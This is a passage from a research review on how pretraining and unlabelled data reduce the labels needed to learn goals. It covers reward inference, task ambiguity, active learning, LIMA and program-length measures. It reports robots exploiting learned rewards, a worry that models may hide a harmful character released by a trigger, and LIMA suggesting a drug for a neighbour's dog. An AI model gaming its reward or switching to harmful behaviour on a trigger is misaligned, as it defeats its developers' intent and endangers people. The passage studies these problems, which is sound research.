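and picks the reward with the highest score, after allowing for a prior. It assumes that Alice is noisily rational, which excludes an Alice who longs to smash the vase and keeps failing. The robot then acts on a weighted sum of the inferred reward and the reward its designers specified.

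Shah and colleagues tested the new algorithm in small grid worlds against two methods that discourage change. In one world, a toy train runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. A robot penalised for any difference from the starting state immediately broke the train to keep it in the same place. The robot using the new algorithm left the train alone, since it could explain the train's movement without Alice's preferences. In another world, the robot saw two apples in a basket and began to pick more, even though it had no specified reward. In a third, one of two batteries was missing and the train was still running, so the robot put the remaining battery in the train, which the other methods treated as unwanted change. It also concluded that Alice disliked having batteries, because that would explain the missing one almost as well.

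The algorithm failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken, and the robot broke the vase. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she could have broken the vase. The robot also needs a rough idea of how long she has been there. If it overestimates the time, it becomes more confident that she wants the vase intact but values apples less, because it infers that someone who picked only two in 100 steps can't have wanted them much.

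In these tests, Shah and colleagues gave the robot the exact rules of its world and a hand-written list of features that might matter, such as the number of broken vases. Choosing those features already removes most candidate goals. The method also can't infer preferences that the world satisfies without anyone's effort. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they didn't put it there, so its presence isn't evidence that they want it.

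### Simulating the past with neural networks

Adding up every possible past is feasible only in tiny worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces the sum with samples. One network predicts the previous action from the current state, another predicts the previous state, and both are run backwards from the observed state to simulate pasts. A third network learns the features from unrewarded experience, so nobody has to write them by hand. The algorithm compares the simulated pasts with what an agent would do under the current reward estimate, and raises the reward for features that are more common in the simulated pasts.

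The contribution of world data is unusually clear here because unrewarded experience supplies the features and the backward model, while a few observed states supply the information about the goal. Lindner and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, using states from agents trained on the true reward. From ten states of a cheetah-like robot running forwards, the method learned behaviour that earned 52% of the original agent's reward. The figure was 59% for running backwards and 34% for balancing a pole.

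A much cruder method, which rewards the robot for staying similar to the average observed state, earned 96% on running backwards. The states include speeds, so a single snapshot of a running robot nearly reveals the goal. The crude method failed almost completely at balancing the pole and couldn't reproduce a skill in which the cheetah balances on its front leg. The full algorithm learned that skill fairly well from a single state, although the robot sometimes fell over. A jumping skill took 50 states, perhaps because one frame of a robot in mid-air could come from many kinds of jump.

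Lindner and colleagues still gave the algorithm a simulator of the robot's world and found the backward models hard to train. They had to limit the simulated past to ten steps, far too few to show why somebody tidied a room or built a house.

The observed states also came from a single agent that was good at its task. Lindner and colleagues point out that Bob's room may be messy because he is too busy to clean it, in which case the mess is weak evidence of how clean he wants the room to be. Most places are also the result of many people acting at once. A street full of parked cars reflects where each driver could park given what the others did, but an algorithm that assumes a single planner would infer that someone wanted the street to be full.

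## Whether pretraining changes which rule is learned from ambiguous labels

Inferring goals from behaviour requires an inductive bias that the behaviour itself can't supply, and pretraining might provide a useful one. Researchers can test this fairly directly by taking networks with different pretraining, training them on labels that fit two rules equally well, and counting the disambiguating examples each network needs before it adopts the intended rule.

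In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) call the underlying problem *task ambiguity*. Suppose a network learns to sort objects from a training set that contains only red squares and blue circles. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape both fit every label, so we can't tell from the labels how the network will sort a blue square. Labelling one blue square would show which rule was intended.

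### Grammar or capital letters

In the most thorough test of this kind, *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built 20 tasks in which a network sorts English sentences into two classes. Each task pairs one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. One linguistic feature is whether the main verb is in its "-ing" form, which is true of "Cats who eat mice are purring" but not of "Cats who are eating mice purr". Surface features, which can be identified without grammar, include whether the sentence contains the word "the" and whether it is in title case, like a headline.

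In the training sentences, the two features are always both present or both absent, so either rule gets every label right. The test sentences have one feature without the other. They also follow different templates from the training sentences, so a network can't succeed by memorising sentence patterns. Warstadt and colleagues summarise the result as a *linguistic bias score*, the correlation between the network's answers and the labels the linguistic rule would give. A score of 1 means the network always follows the linguistic rule, and −1 means it always follows the surface rule.

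They pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, three on each of four amounts of text: 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words. They then trained each network on each task, with disambiguating examples making up 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 training sentences. The study took 3,471 training runs.

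Before comparing preferences, Warstadt and colleagues checked that the networks could represent the features. In these control tasks, the labels depended on only one feature, and most networks scored nearly perfectly on sentences from unfamiliar templates. The main exceptions were networks pretrained on fewer than 100 million words, which did poorly on two of the linguistic features. The comparison excludes runs that failed these checks.

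A network could represent a linguistic feature without using it. When the labels were ambiguous, all 12 of the newly pretrained networks were clearly biased towards surface rules. Only the public model applied the linguistic rule with any regularity, but it also applied the surface rule much of the time.

| Words of pretraining | Disambiguating sentences, out of 10,000, at which the linguistic rule overtook the surface rule |
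|---|---|
| 1 million | Never fully, even with 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | Already partly with none |

These figures combine all 20 tasks, and individual tasks differed a lot. When the choice was between irregular past-tense verbs and title case, the networks trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100 disambiguating sentences, while the public model needed 10. Since Warstadt and colleagues tried only a few amounts, the reduction on this task could be as small as threefold or much more than tenfold. The networks were especially likely to learn the title case rule. They were much less likely to learn a rule based on sentence length, and most of them learned the linguistic rule instead without any disambiguating examples.

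An ideal learner that treated every label as correct would drop the surface rule after one sentence that contradicted it. Real networks may need more such sentences, because a rule that fails on ten sentences still fits the other 9,990, and a network can treat the ten as exceptions.

Wentworth hoped that a few labels could point to a concept that a model already has. The results for the smaller networks show that having the concept isn't enough, because a network trained on labels that fit two concepts tends to learn the one it already favours. But pretraining on plain text can change which concept a network favours. Networks pretrained on more text needed fewer labels to learn a rule about verbs, even though none of that text was labelled to show that verbs matter more than capital letters.

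Increasing the pretraining text 3,000-fold, from 10 million words to 30 billion, saved at most about 100 labels per task. That can still be worthwhile, since text is easy to collect and one pretrained model can serve many tasks.

### Half as many examples of zero

*Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) measures the saving with tighter control over the pretraining text. The experiment trained networks the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on 10,000 arithmetic problems such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. Zero appeared only as the last digit of answers like 10 and 20. These problems do not determine how to treat zero as a number, and every test problem depended on this, such as 3 − 3 = 0.

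Some of the networks were pretrained to predict English text. Zeng and colleagues removed arithmetic from this text by turning numerals into words and discarding documents with symbols such as "+". Pretraining could therefore teach a network about words like "nothing", but not about sums.

No network learned to handle zero without examples. The pretrained network got more than 60% of the test problems right with 64 problems involving zero in the training set, and more than 90% with 1,024. Networks without pretraining needed about twice as many examples to do equally well. Zeng and colleagues estimate that pretraining reduced the number of examples needed by an average of 48.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 41.2% to 55.9%.

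Zeng and colleagues also tested two public models with a billion parameters each, one of them trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. Zero was common in the models' training data, so the researchers replaced the digits with new symbols. Neither model generalised to the new symbol for zero without examples. A model that already has a concept may therefore still need labels to connect it to an unfamiliar task, much as the small RoBERTa networks needed labels to use grammar they could already represent.

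### Evidence from later language models

The models in the grammar experiment are old and very small. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words, tested entries on tasks from the same experiment. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that most entries still tended to learn rules based on surface features. A few network designs scored well, sometimes better than Llama 2, which was pretrained on trillions of words. *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (2023) reports that one entry, BootBERT, scored −9.7 after 10 million words and 27.7 after 100 million, apparently on the same scale multiplied by 100. More text helped BootBERT, but the results of the better designs show that the rule a network learns doesn't depend only on the amount of text.

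Much larger models still take shortcuts. In a common language task, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, and in many training sets the answer is usually yes when the sentences share many words. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) describes how large language models trained on such data tend to answer yes when the words overlap, even if the second sentence contradicts the first.

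Large models can also learn a rule from examples in a prompt, without further training. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, tested this with sentences such as "The researcher is in the museum". The label might depend on whether the subject is human or on whether the place is indoors. People and models labelled up to 20 sentences one at a time, seeing the right answer after each guess. If the two features vary independently, an ideal learner needs three examples on average to identify the rule. The first shows how each feature would map to the labels, and each later one has an even chance of ruling out one of the features.

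OpenAI's largest model without human-feedback training (175 billion parameters) did worse than the people. The largest models with this training did better than the people, but still considerably worse than the ideal learner. Size and feedback training were both necessary for this improvement, and feedback training made one smaller model worse. Pretraining alone therefore didn't make these models good at resolving ambiguity.

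Labels on one task can teach a model how to use labels on another, so some of the missing reward data could come from other tasks. Tamkin and colleagues trained ordinary language models on a small number of ambiguous problems, then tested them on problems about different features. The models did much better than before and outperformed models trained on human feedback. Training on unambiguous problems didn't have this effect.

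### The same cheese for different reasons

The closest recent counterpart to the grammar experiment is *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), which concerns values. It starts from the problem that demonstrations of good behaviour don't fully determine how a model should behave in other situations. The paper adds a *midtraining* stage in which a model reads documents that discuss its developers' statement of how it should behave. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines midtraining as any stage between pretraining and the final training on a target task.

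The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes two identical models that were first trained on different documents. One set explained certain cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese and disliking Brie de Meaux, through pro-American values, and the other explained them through affordability. Both models then learned the preferences from the same data. According to Li and colleagues, models with identical later training can adopt different values depending on what they were trained on first.

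This is strong evidence that text can determine which of two reasons a model learns when the labels fit both, but weaker evidence that ordinary text will lead it to the reason the designers intended. Li and colleagues wrote the documents to explain what a developer wants, so they are closer to reward data in prose than to world data. The experiment also works equally well in both directions. If a model's pretraining text happened to favour thrift as an explanation for food choices, the model would learn thrift from the cheese data even if its designers had patriotism in mind.

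Later training can also weaken what a model learned in pretraining. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) cites a study by Tice and colleagues in which pretraining data about well-behaved AI systems cut scores for misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, but later training reduced this effect.

Training on correct labels can make a model worse at the intended task in a new setting. In *Represented but misread* (2026), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to judge whether a person or a machine had written a text. After training on correct labels, the model did worse than chance on short chat messages, and worse than after training on random labels. The researchers' explanation is that the properties that separate human from machine writing in news don't separate them in the same way in chats, so the rule the model learned from its labels gave wrong answers there.

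### Choosing which examples to label

Examples that show which rule is intended are often rare, so labelling examples at random wastes most of the effort. In Waterbirds, a standard image benchmark, researchers pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. The intended task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, so the background predicts the label almost as well as the bird does. A hundred training images chosen at random for labelling would include only about five birds on the wrong background.

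A network could do better by selecting which examples get labelled, a method called *active learning*. Tamkin and colleagues, who posed the puzzle of the red squares and blue circles, used a simple version. They trained the network on a small labelled set, added labels for the unlabelled examples where it was least confident, then retrained it and repeated the process.

On Waterbirds, a pretrained network that chose its own examples needed one fifth of the labels that the same network needed when the examples were random. With equal numbers of labels, choosing raised average accuracy by 11 percentage points. Most of this came from birds on the wrong background, where accuracy rose by 25 points. On three other datasets the saving was smaller:

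- 1.8 times fewer labels for identifying animals in photographs from wildlife cameras
- 1.6 times fewer for spotting people in photographs where people usually appear with buildings and rarely with trees
- 1.3 times fewer for predicting the star ratings of Amazon reviews.

Image networks without pretraining did not improve by selecting their own examples, and sometimes did worse. Each comparison is between two ways of selecting labels for the same network, so it doesn't count any labels that pretraining saves by giving the network better features.

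Tamkin and colleagues propose an explanation based on how a network represents pictures. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. Two groups of pictures are *linearly separable* if a flat boundary divides their points. If birds and backgrounds each have their own direction in this space, a duck on a lawn moves the network towards one answer because of the bird and towards the other because of the background. The network's confidence is therefore low, and the picture is chosen for labelling. If the network doesn't represent birds and backgrounds separately, low confidence may have nothing to do with the conflict between them.

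As a check, Tamkin and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to identify the combination of bird and background from these numbers. The four combinations were equally common, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The classifiers averaged 40% accuracy with the pretrained network and 31% with the other one. This supports the explanation, although the difference is modest compared with a fivefold reduction in labels.

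The result also doesn't isolate the effect of unlabelled world data, because the image networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people had labelled with the names of objects. Those labels teach a network to pay attention to objects, though they don't specify how to classify the Waterbirds images. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on plain text and used for the Amazon reviews, showed the smallest reduction in the labels needed. Pretraining also has to suit the task. On images of tumour tissue and satellite photographs, which look little like ImageNet, choosing which examples to label was no better than picking them at random, and in some cases worse.

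### Listing the rival rules first

Using a network's uncertainty to choose which examples to label only works if the network is uncertain about some of them. If every labelled cow stands on grass and every labelled camel on sand, a network may learn to classify by background and confidently label a cow in the desert as a camel. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) addresses this by making the network learn several rules before anyone chooses between them.

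Their network has two or more output "heads", each of which gives its own answer. Every head must fit the labelled pictures. The heads also see unlabelled pictures from the setting where the network will be used, and training penalises them for giving answers that depend on each other. It minimises

errors on labelled pictures + λ₁ × (mutual information between each pair of heads on unlabelled pictures) + λ₂ × (penalty for lopsided answers),

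where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's. It is a better target than simple disagreement, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to its neighbour on the new pictures would disagree everywhere while relying on exactly the same feature.

People then label the pictures on which the heads differ most, and the method keeps the head that gets most of them right. Choosing between two heads takes one bit, so one correct label can be enough.

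Lee and colleagues tested this on datasets where both rules fitted every labelled picture. Their method did better with four labels from the new setting than two other methods did with 128. On this version of Waterbirds, it got 82.4% accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background, while other ways of training a pair of models got between 33% and 36%. In another test, each picture showed a handwritten digit beside a photograph of a car or truck, and the labels fitted both. On new combinations, existing methods did no better than chance, while Lee and colleagues' method got over 75%, and one label was enough to select the right head.

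It did less well on a standard set of celebrity photographs in which the unintended feature imperfectly predicts the label. It scored 55% on the group it handled worst, compared with 81% for the best rival method. However, that rival was tuned with labels that identified the groups, and without them it fell to 41%.

This is a clear case of unlabelled data replacing labels. It works because the unlabelled pictures include cows on sand and camels on grass, for which the two rules give different answers. If the unlabelled pictures paired animals with backgrounds in the same way as the labelled ones, the network could not separate the rules, however many pictures it saw.

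### When more information makes a learner worse

Other experiments support the view that a learner with more information has more ways to go wrong. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by copying a person. If the network sees only the road, it has to learn to brake for pedestrians. If it also sees the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, it can learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the driver's actions almost perfectly but is useless when the network is driving, because the light comes on only after somebody has braked.

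They reproduced the problem in five simple control tasks and video games by showing the network its previous action. In the game Pong, the extra information made the network better at predicting an expert's moves and worse at playing. They also point to an earlier study by other researchers in a realistic driving game:

| | Prediction error (perplexity, lower is better) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
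|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the car's past positions | 0.834 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without them | 0.989 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

De Haan and colleagues' remedy resembles the method with several heads. They trained one network to act using any subset of its inputs, then identified the right subset either by asking the expert about situations in which the subsets led to different actions, or by trying the subsets out and recording the total reward. Tens of trial runs were enough in the simplest tasks, and only trial runs worked in the video games. A standard method that asks the expert about whatever situations the learner encounters needed hundreds of answers on one task and tens of thousands on another to do as well as their method.

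The experiments are limited because de Haan and colleagues added the misleading signal by hand to simplified environments, as *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out. Their networks also had no pretraining. An extra input isn't the same as knowledge about the world, and a learner that knew braking causes brake lights might have rejected the bad rule.

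So far, pretraining hasn't eliminated the problem in robots. Vision-language-action models are pretrained on large numbers of images and texts, then learn to control robots by copying demonstrations. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reviews work in which such general-purpose models tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. It calls this kind of failure "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". Some researchers instead blame the difference between the situations in the demonstrations and those the robot gets into by itself.

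### Accurate rewards that produce bad behaviour

The same confusion can affect a learned reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robots on 52,326 comparisons each. They generated the comparisons from the true reward, so there were no rater mistakes, and gave the reward models all the information the true reward depended on. They then trained each robot on the learned reward and measured how often it succeeded.

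| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast. In the comparisons, high joint speeds were weakly correlated with high reward, and spinning produced speeds far beyond any in the training data. The feeding robot moved the spoon behind the person's head. Nearly all the examples approached the mouth from the front, so "move the spoon further back" fitted them about as well as "bring the spoon to the mouth". In both cases the learned reward gave the bad behaviour a higher score than the behaviour of a robot trained on the true reward. Later work, including *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024),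 links such errors to the CoinRun agent's confusion of the coin with the right-hand wall.

Accuracy on familiar comparisons predicted these failures poorly. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. Mistakes by simulated raters also made behaviour much worse while barely changing the accuracy. Penalising the reaching robot for leaving familiar situations didn't stop it from exploiting the learned reward, and it performed even worse.

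The robot did better at the reaching task as Tien and colleagues removed more of the irrelevant measurements, which fits the view that richer representations multiply candidate goals. However, their itch-scratching task supports the opposite view. More comparisons, a larger reward model and the removal of irrelevant measurements all failed there. Performance rose sharply only when they gave the reward model one more input recording whether the robot had successfully scratched.

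Scratching combines contact, movement and limited force, and the reward model couldn't assemble the concept from raw measurements even with over 50,000 comparisons. It could use the concept once researchers supplied it by hand, and defenders of pretraining expect world data to supply such concepts. Whether a richer world model helps therefore depends on which concepts it adds and how much weight they get, as the arithmetic of candidate goals also implied. The reward models in these experiments were small networks without pretraining, so we can't tell from them whether the added concepts would help or hurt overall in a reward model built on a language model.

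### Why a rule about verbs is not a goal

Pretraining may help less with goals than it did in the grammar experiment. RoBERTa was pretrained to fill in missing words, and grammar helps with that in almost every sentence, while title case matters mainly in headings. There was therefore reason to expect pretraining to favour the intended rule, which was about grammar. Text reflects both what is good for the user and what the user will approve of, so there is no such clear reason to expect pretraining to favour the first over the second.

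Warstadt and colleagues expected a network to need more pretraining to learn to prefer harder concepts, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Judging that takes grammar, word meanings and knowledge of the world together, and most human goals are at least as complicated.

A network that sorts sentences doesn't affect which sentences it sees next, but training a robot on a learned reward leads it to situations where that reward is high, and those may be the situations where the reward is wrong. The spinning arm would never have appeared in a test that only sorted recorded movements, so the learned reward would have passed.

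These experiments also rely on someone knowing the right answer. Warstadt and colleagues could tell which sentences had irregular verbs, and anyone can recognise a cow in the desert. But goals have to cover outcomes that look good to a rater and aren't, where the labels themselves may favour the wrong rule. The bird pictures also leave out the rival goal of pleasing the rater, because a network that sorts them has no concept of a rater.

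## How many labels and how much information a pretrained model needs

Researchers have used anything from 16 annotated recordings to 200,000 comparisons to teach a system what to do. These counts are hard to compare because some systems only had to learn a skill that a program can score, while others had to write answers that people like. Few of the experiments varied only the amount of world data, so most of the counts don't show how much that data reduced the number of labels needed.

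### Robots and games without pretraining

The 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues with simulated robots and Atari games are a useful baseline because the agents had no pretraining. People compared pairs of one- to two-second clips, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. No task needed more than about five hours of human time.

| Task | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
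| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Clear progress on most games, and as good as the true reward on some |
| Backflips by a hopping robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A cheetah-like robot moving on one leg | 800 | Learned |
| Staying level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | Level for much of the time |

The claim that feedback covered less than 1% of the agents' behaviour follows from these counts. Each Atari comparison showed two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 comparisons covered at most 275,000 of a run's 50 million steps, or 0.55%. The reward model scored the rest. Those steps gave the agent practice at earning a high score, but they didn't improve the reward model's estimate of what people wanted, because it learned only from the comparisons.

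A few hundred comparisons were enough for the robots partly because their goals were simple, with true rewards that were quadratic functions of quantities such as distance, position and speed. Games were harder, and in Space Invaders and Breakout, agents trained on comparisons never did as well as agents trained on the true reward, even when a program answered every comparison correctly.

Christiano and colleagues also removed hints from the supposedly unlabelled data. In the standard robot tasks, an episode may end when the robot falls over, which gives a learner information about the task. They replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about, and covered the scores on the Atari screens. Without these changes, the agents would have seemed to learn more from the comparisons than they did.

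The timing of the comparisons mattered too. When a program supplied all the comparisons at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The early clips didn't cover the situations that the agent later reached by pursuing its learned reward.

### Unlabelled recordings in place of annotations

In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) used unlabelled data to train the reward model itself. A simulated robot arm had to learn four tasks from camera images, such as putting an object into a box. Each task had about 8,000 recordings of earlier attempts, half of them available for training the reward model. The reward model was given frame-by-frame labels showing when the task was solved for only 16 to 47 of the successful recordings.

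A reward model trained on these labels alone gave uneven results, and on some tasks the arm did worse than one that just copied the successful recordings. Adding the thousands of unlabelled recordings brought the arm's performance close to that of one trained on the true reward.

Their method treats every unlabelled frame as a failure. This mislabels some successful frames, but only a few, because each recording stops 20 steps after the arm succeeds. The other frames give the reward model many examples of how a scene can look when the task isn't finished. The method therefore depends on success at the task being rare in the recordings. If the arm had already solved the task in most frames, it would have trained the reward model to classify success as failure.

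With the unlabelled recordings, using eight times as many labels made little difference. Without the recordings, the extra labels improved the results, but seldom to the level that the original labels reached with the recordings. On most tasks, then, the unlabelled recordings reduced the number of labels needed by more than seven-eighths.

That figure leaves out another 59 to 101 recordings per task that Konyushkova and colleagues labelled to choose between reward models, which bring the total to between 95 and 117. The labels came from the true reward, so they contained no rater mistakes. The learned rewards also had errors, and only some training methods worked despite them. The arm did well with the method the researchers chose, but another method made reasonable progress on two tasks with the true reward and almost none with a learned one.

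### A thousand examples for a chatbot

Language models start with far more world data than the robot arm had. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that later training teaches it which format to use when it talks to people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training.

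"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 prompts with good answers, without preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. Three-quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the others. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other chatbots on 300 new prompts. They judged its response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

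Some abilities took even fewer examples. LIMA's training set contained no conversations with more than one turn, and in a test of ten such conversations, 45% of its replies were excellent. Adding 30 of these conversations raised that to 76% and cut failures from 15 in 42 replies to one in 46. More examples of the same kind didn't help, however. When the researchers trained a smaller model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers, ChatGPT's ratings of its responses stayed flat. Filtering the answers for quality raised the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale.

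A thousand examples contain much more reward data than a thousand comparisons. LIMA's examples total about 750,000 tokens, or roughly 2 million bits at the 3 bits per token estimated for pretraining. Many other people's judgments also went into them. Each of the 400 Stack Exchange answers had a score of at least ten, so users had cast at least 4,000 upvotes for them before Zhou and colleagues selected them.

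### Sounding like an assistant

To find out what LIMA's 1,000 examples taught, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on them and another on 1,000 school maths word problems from GSM8K. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new problems, about a third of the maths copy's 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o judged the LIMA copy's answers better in 84.4% of comparisons and the maths copy's better in only 0.24%.

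A breakdown of the mistakes showed two different patterns. Models learned the right format for an answer from about 100 examples, while their reasoning kept improving as the number of examples rose into the thousands. Across several tasks and families of models, the score roughly followed a power law,

score ∝ (number of examples)^(1/b),

where b depends on the model and the task. Each doubling of the examples multiplies the score by the same factor, so there is no particular number at which the model has learned the task.

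*MetaAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises related objections to the LIMA experiment. The 43% figure against GPT-4 counts ties as successes, while raters preferred LIMA's response only 18% of the time and GPT-4's 57%. The post also objects that Zhou and colleagues ran no standard benchmark tests. One commenter replied that human judgments are generally better than benchmarks, since a model may have seen the benchmark questions in training, and that GPT-4 was the hardest possible competitor.

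There is less evidence on safety. LIMA's training set included 13 examples of refusing a harmful request, and the model then responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including six of the ten with malicious intent. When asked what to slip into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended a drug. According to the post, no other chatbot took this test, so there is no baseline for the result.

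The post's most general objection is that a base model can represent both a helpful assistant and a character who behaves like one until some trigger and then turns harmful. Both fit every example in a set of good answers, so more examples can't separate them. The post concludes that training on examples can't eliminate harmful responses, but that RLHF might. A commenter objected that eliminating them was never part of the superficial alignment hypothesis. How much the harmful character matters depends on the weight the base model initially gives it, which the LIMA experiment didn't measure.

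Another commenter said that "99.7% aligned" could mean either that 99.7% of responses are good or that there is a 99.7% chance that the system will always be safe, whatever anyone asks. The first would be disastrous for a system whose worst responses could kill everyone. LIMA's test of 30 prompts can provide evidence only about the first meaning.

### Measuring adaptation in bits

Both sides of this argument used "knowledge" and "capabilities" loosely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a length in bits. They describe a task as a distribution of inputs together with a rule for scoring answers. The complexity of a task T at a score δ is then

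C(T, δ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T.

A program that solves 90% of school maths problems would presumably be very long, because it would have to understand English, plan and calculate. The program can be shorter if it has access to a language model with weights θ:

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T, given θ.

The difference between the two lengths, C(T, δ) and C(T, δ | θ), is the information the model contains about the task. The superficial alignment hypothesis is that many tasks with a high C(T, δ) have a low C(T, δ | θ). A reviewer of Wentworth's essay had expected someone to formalize the idea that how much information it takes to specify a goal depends on what the learner already knows. Conditional complexity does this for any task with a scoring rule.

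No procedure can compute these shortest lengths in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues look for the shortest programs they can find. They build them in three ways:

- A prompt program contains a few worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and puts them in front of each question.
- A data program contains training examples, trains the model on them and then answers the questions.
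- An adapter program contains a small set of extra weights to add to the model, usually at 16 bits per weight.

Each program's length includes its Python script but not the standard software libraries it uses. The model itself compresses the text of prompts and training examples. A token to which the model gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Examples to which the model already gives high probability therefore add few bits to the program's length.

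Short programs raised the base models' scores substantially. None of the three models solved more than 29.6% of the GSM8K problems unaided. A 4,358-bit (545-byte) program raised the accuracy of Olmo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to 72.2%. A 3,992-bit program raised the smaller Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. In a prompt program, the scripts alone take up 3,704 bits. If the 4,358-bit program is a prompt, as most of the shortest programs are, only about 650 bits of it are examples and explanation.

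Further improvement took far more bits. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 1.2 million bits, so the last six percentage points took about 275 times as many bits as everything before them. Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million bits (about 3 megabytes) to reach its best score on a test of following instructions. A third model, SmolLM3, kept improving on GSM8K until the program reached about 6 gigabytes.

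This helps reconcile LIMA with the criticism by Raghavendra and colleagues. A few examples can bring a model most of the way to its best score, even though reaching that score takes many more. Whether later training counts as superficial depends on the score developers require, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to name one.

Pretraining raised the best score reached with Olmo3-7B on GSM8K from 1.1%, when the network's weights were random, to 67.6%. On the instruction test, it raised the best score from 26.6% to 68.5%. The further training that turns a base model into a chatbot raised these scores again, and much shorter programs were enough to reach them. Programs longer than about 10,000 bits then added little. But that training had included practice problems for both tests, so it had already supplied some of the information that the programs would otherwise have needed to provide.

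How many bits pretraining saves is still unknown, because measuring it would require finding the shortest program that works without a pretrained model. The saving is at most about the size of the model, since a program could always contain a copy of it. For Olmo3-7B, at 16 bits per weight, that is about 14 gigabytes.

These lengths are for skills, not goals. Vergara-Browne and colleagues call their models "adapted" to a task rather than "aligned" to avoid confusion with AI safety research. Each of their tasks has a rule that scores any answer. Developers have no such rule for an intended goal, which is why they need raters. Two programs with the same score also count as equally good, even if they would behave differently in situations the test doesn't cover.

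### Small changes that take many rewards to find

A short program may still take a lot of reward data to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure only the finished program, not the data used to find it. For example, they trained their GSM8K adapters on a set of 395,000 examples, but an adapter program contains only the resulting weights.

The gap is especially wide in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026). Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K by training only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in total. A fixed recipe spreads the effect of those numbers across the network. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%, and with 120 numbers it reached 95%.

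The 13 numbers contain 208 bits. To set them, training made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass. Marking every attempt right or wrong gave 90,000 rewards of at most one bit each. Learning a change from rewards takes more bits than describing it, because the learner has to search for the change using signals that are mostly redundant.

Training the same 13 numbers on written solutions instead of rewards was less effective, giving 83%, and training 120 numbers gave only 84%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a reward contains less information than a written solution, but all of it is about success. In their account, a written solution also contains many details that don't affect whether it is right, such as its wording, and training doesn't separate these from the details that matter.

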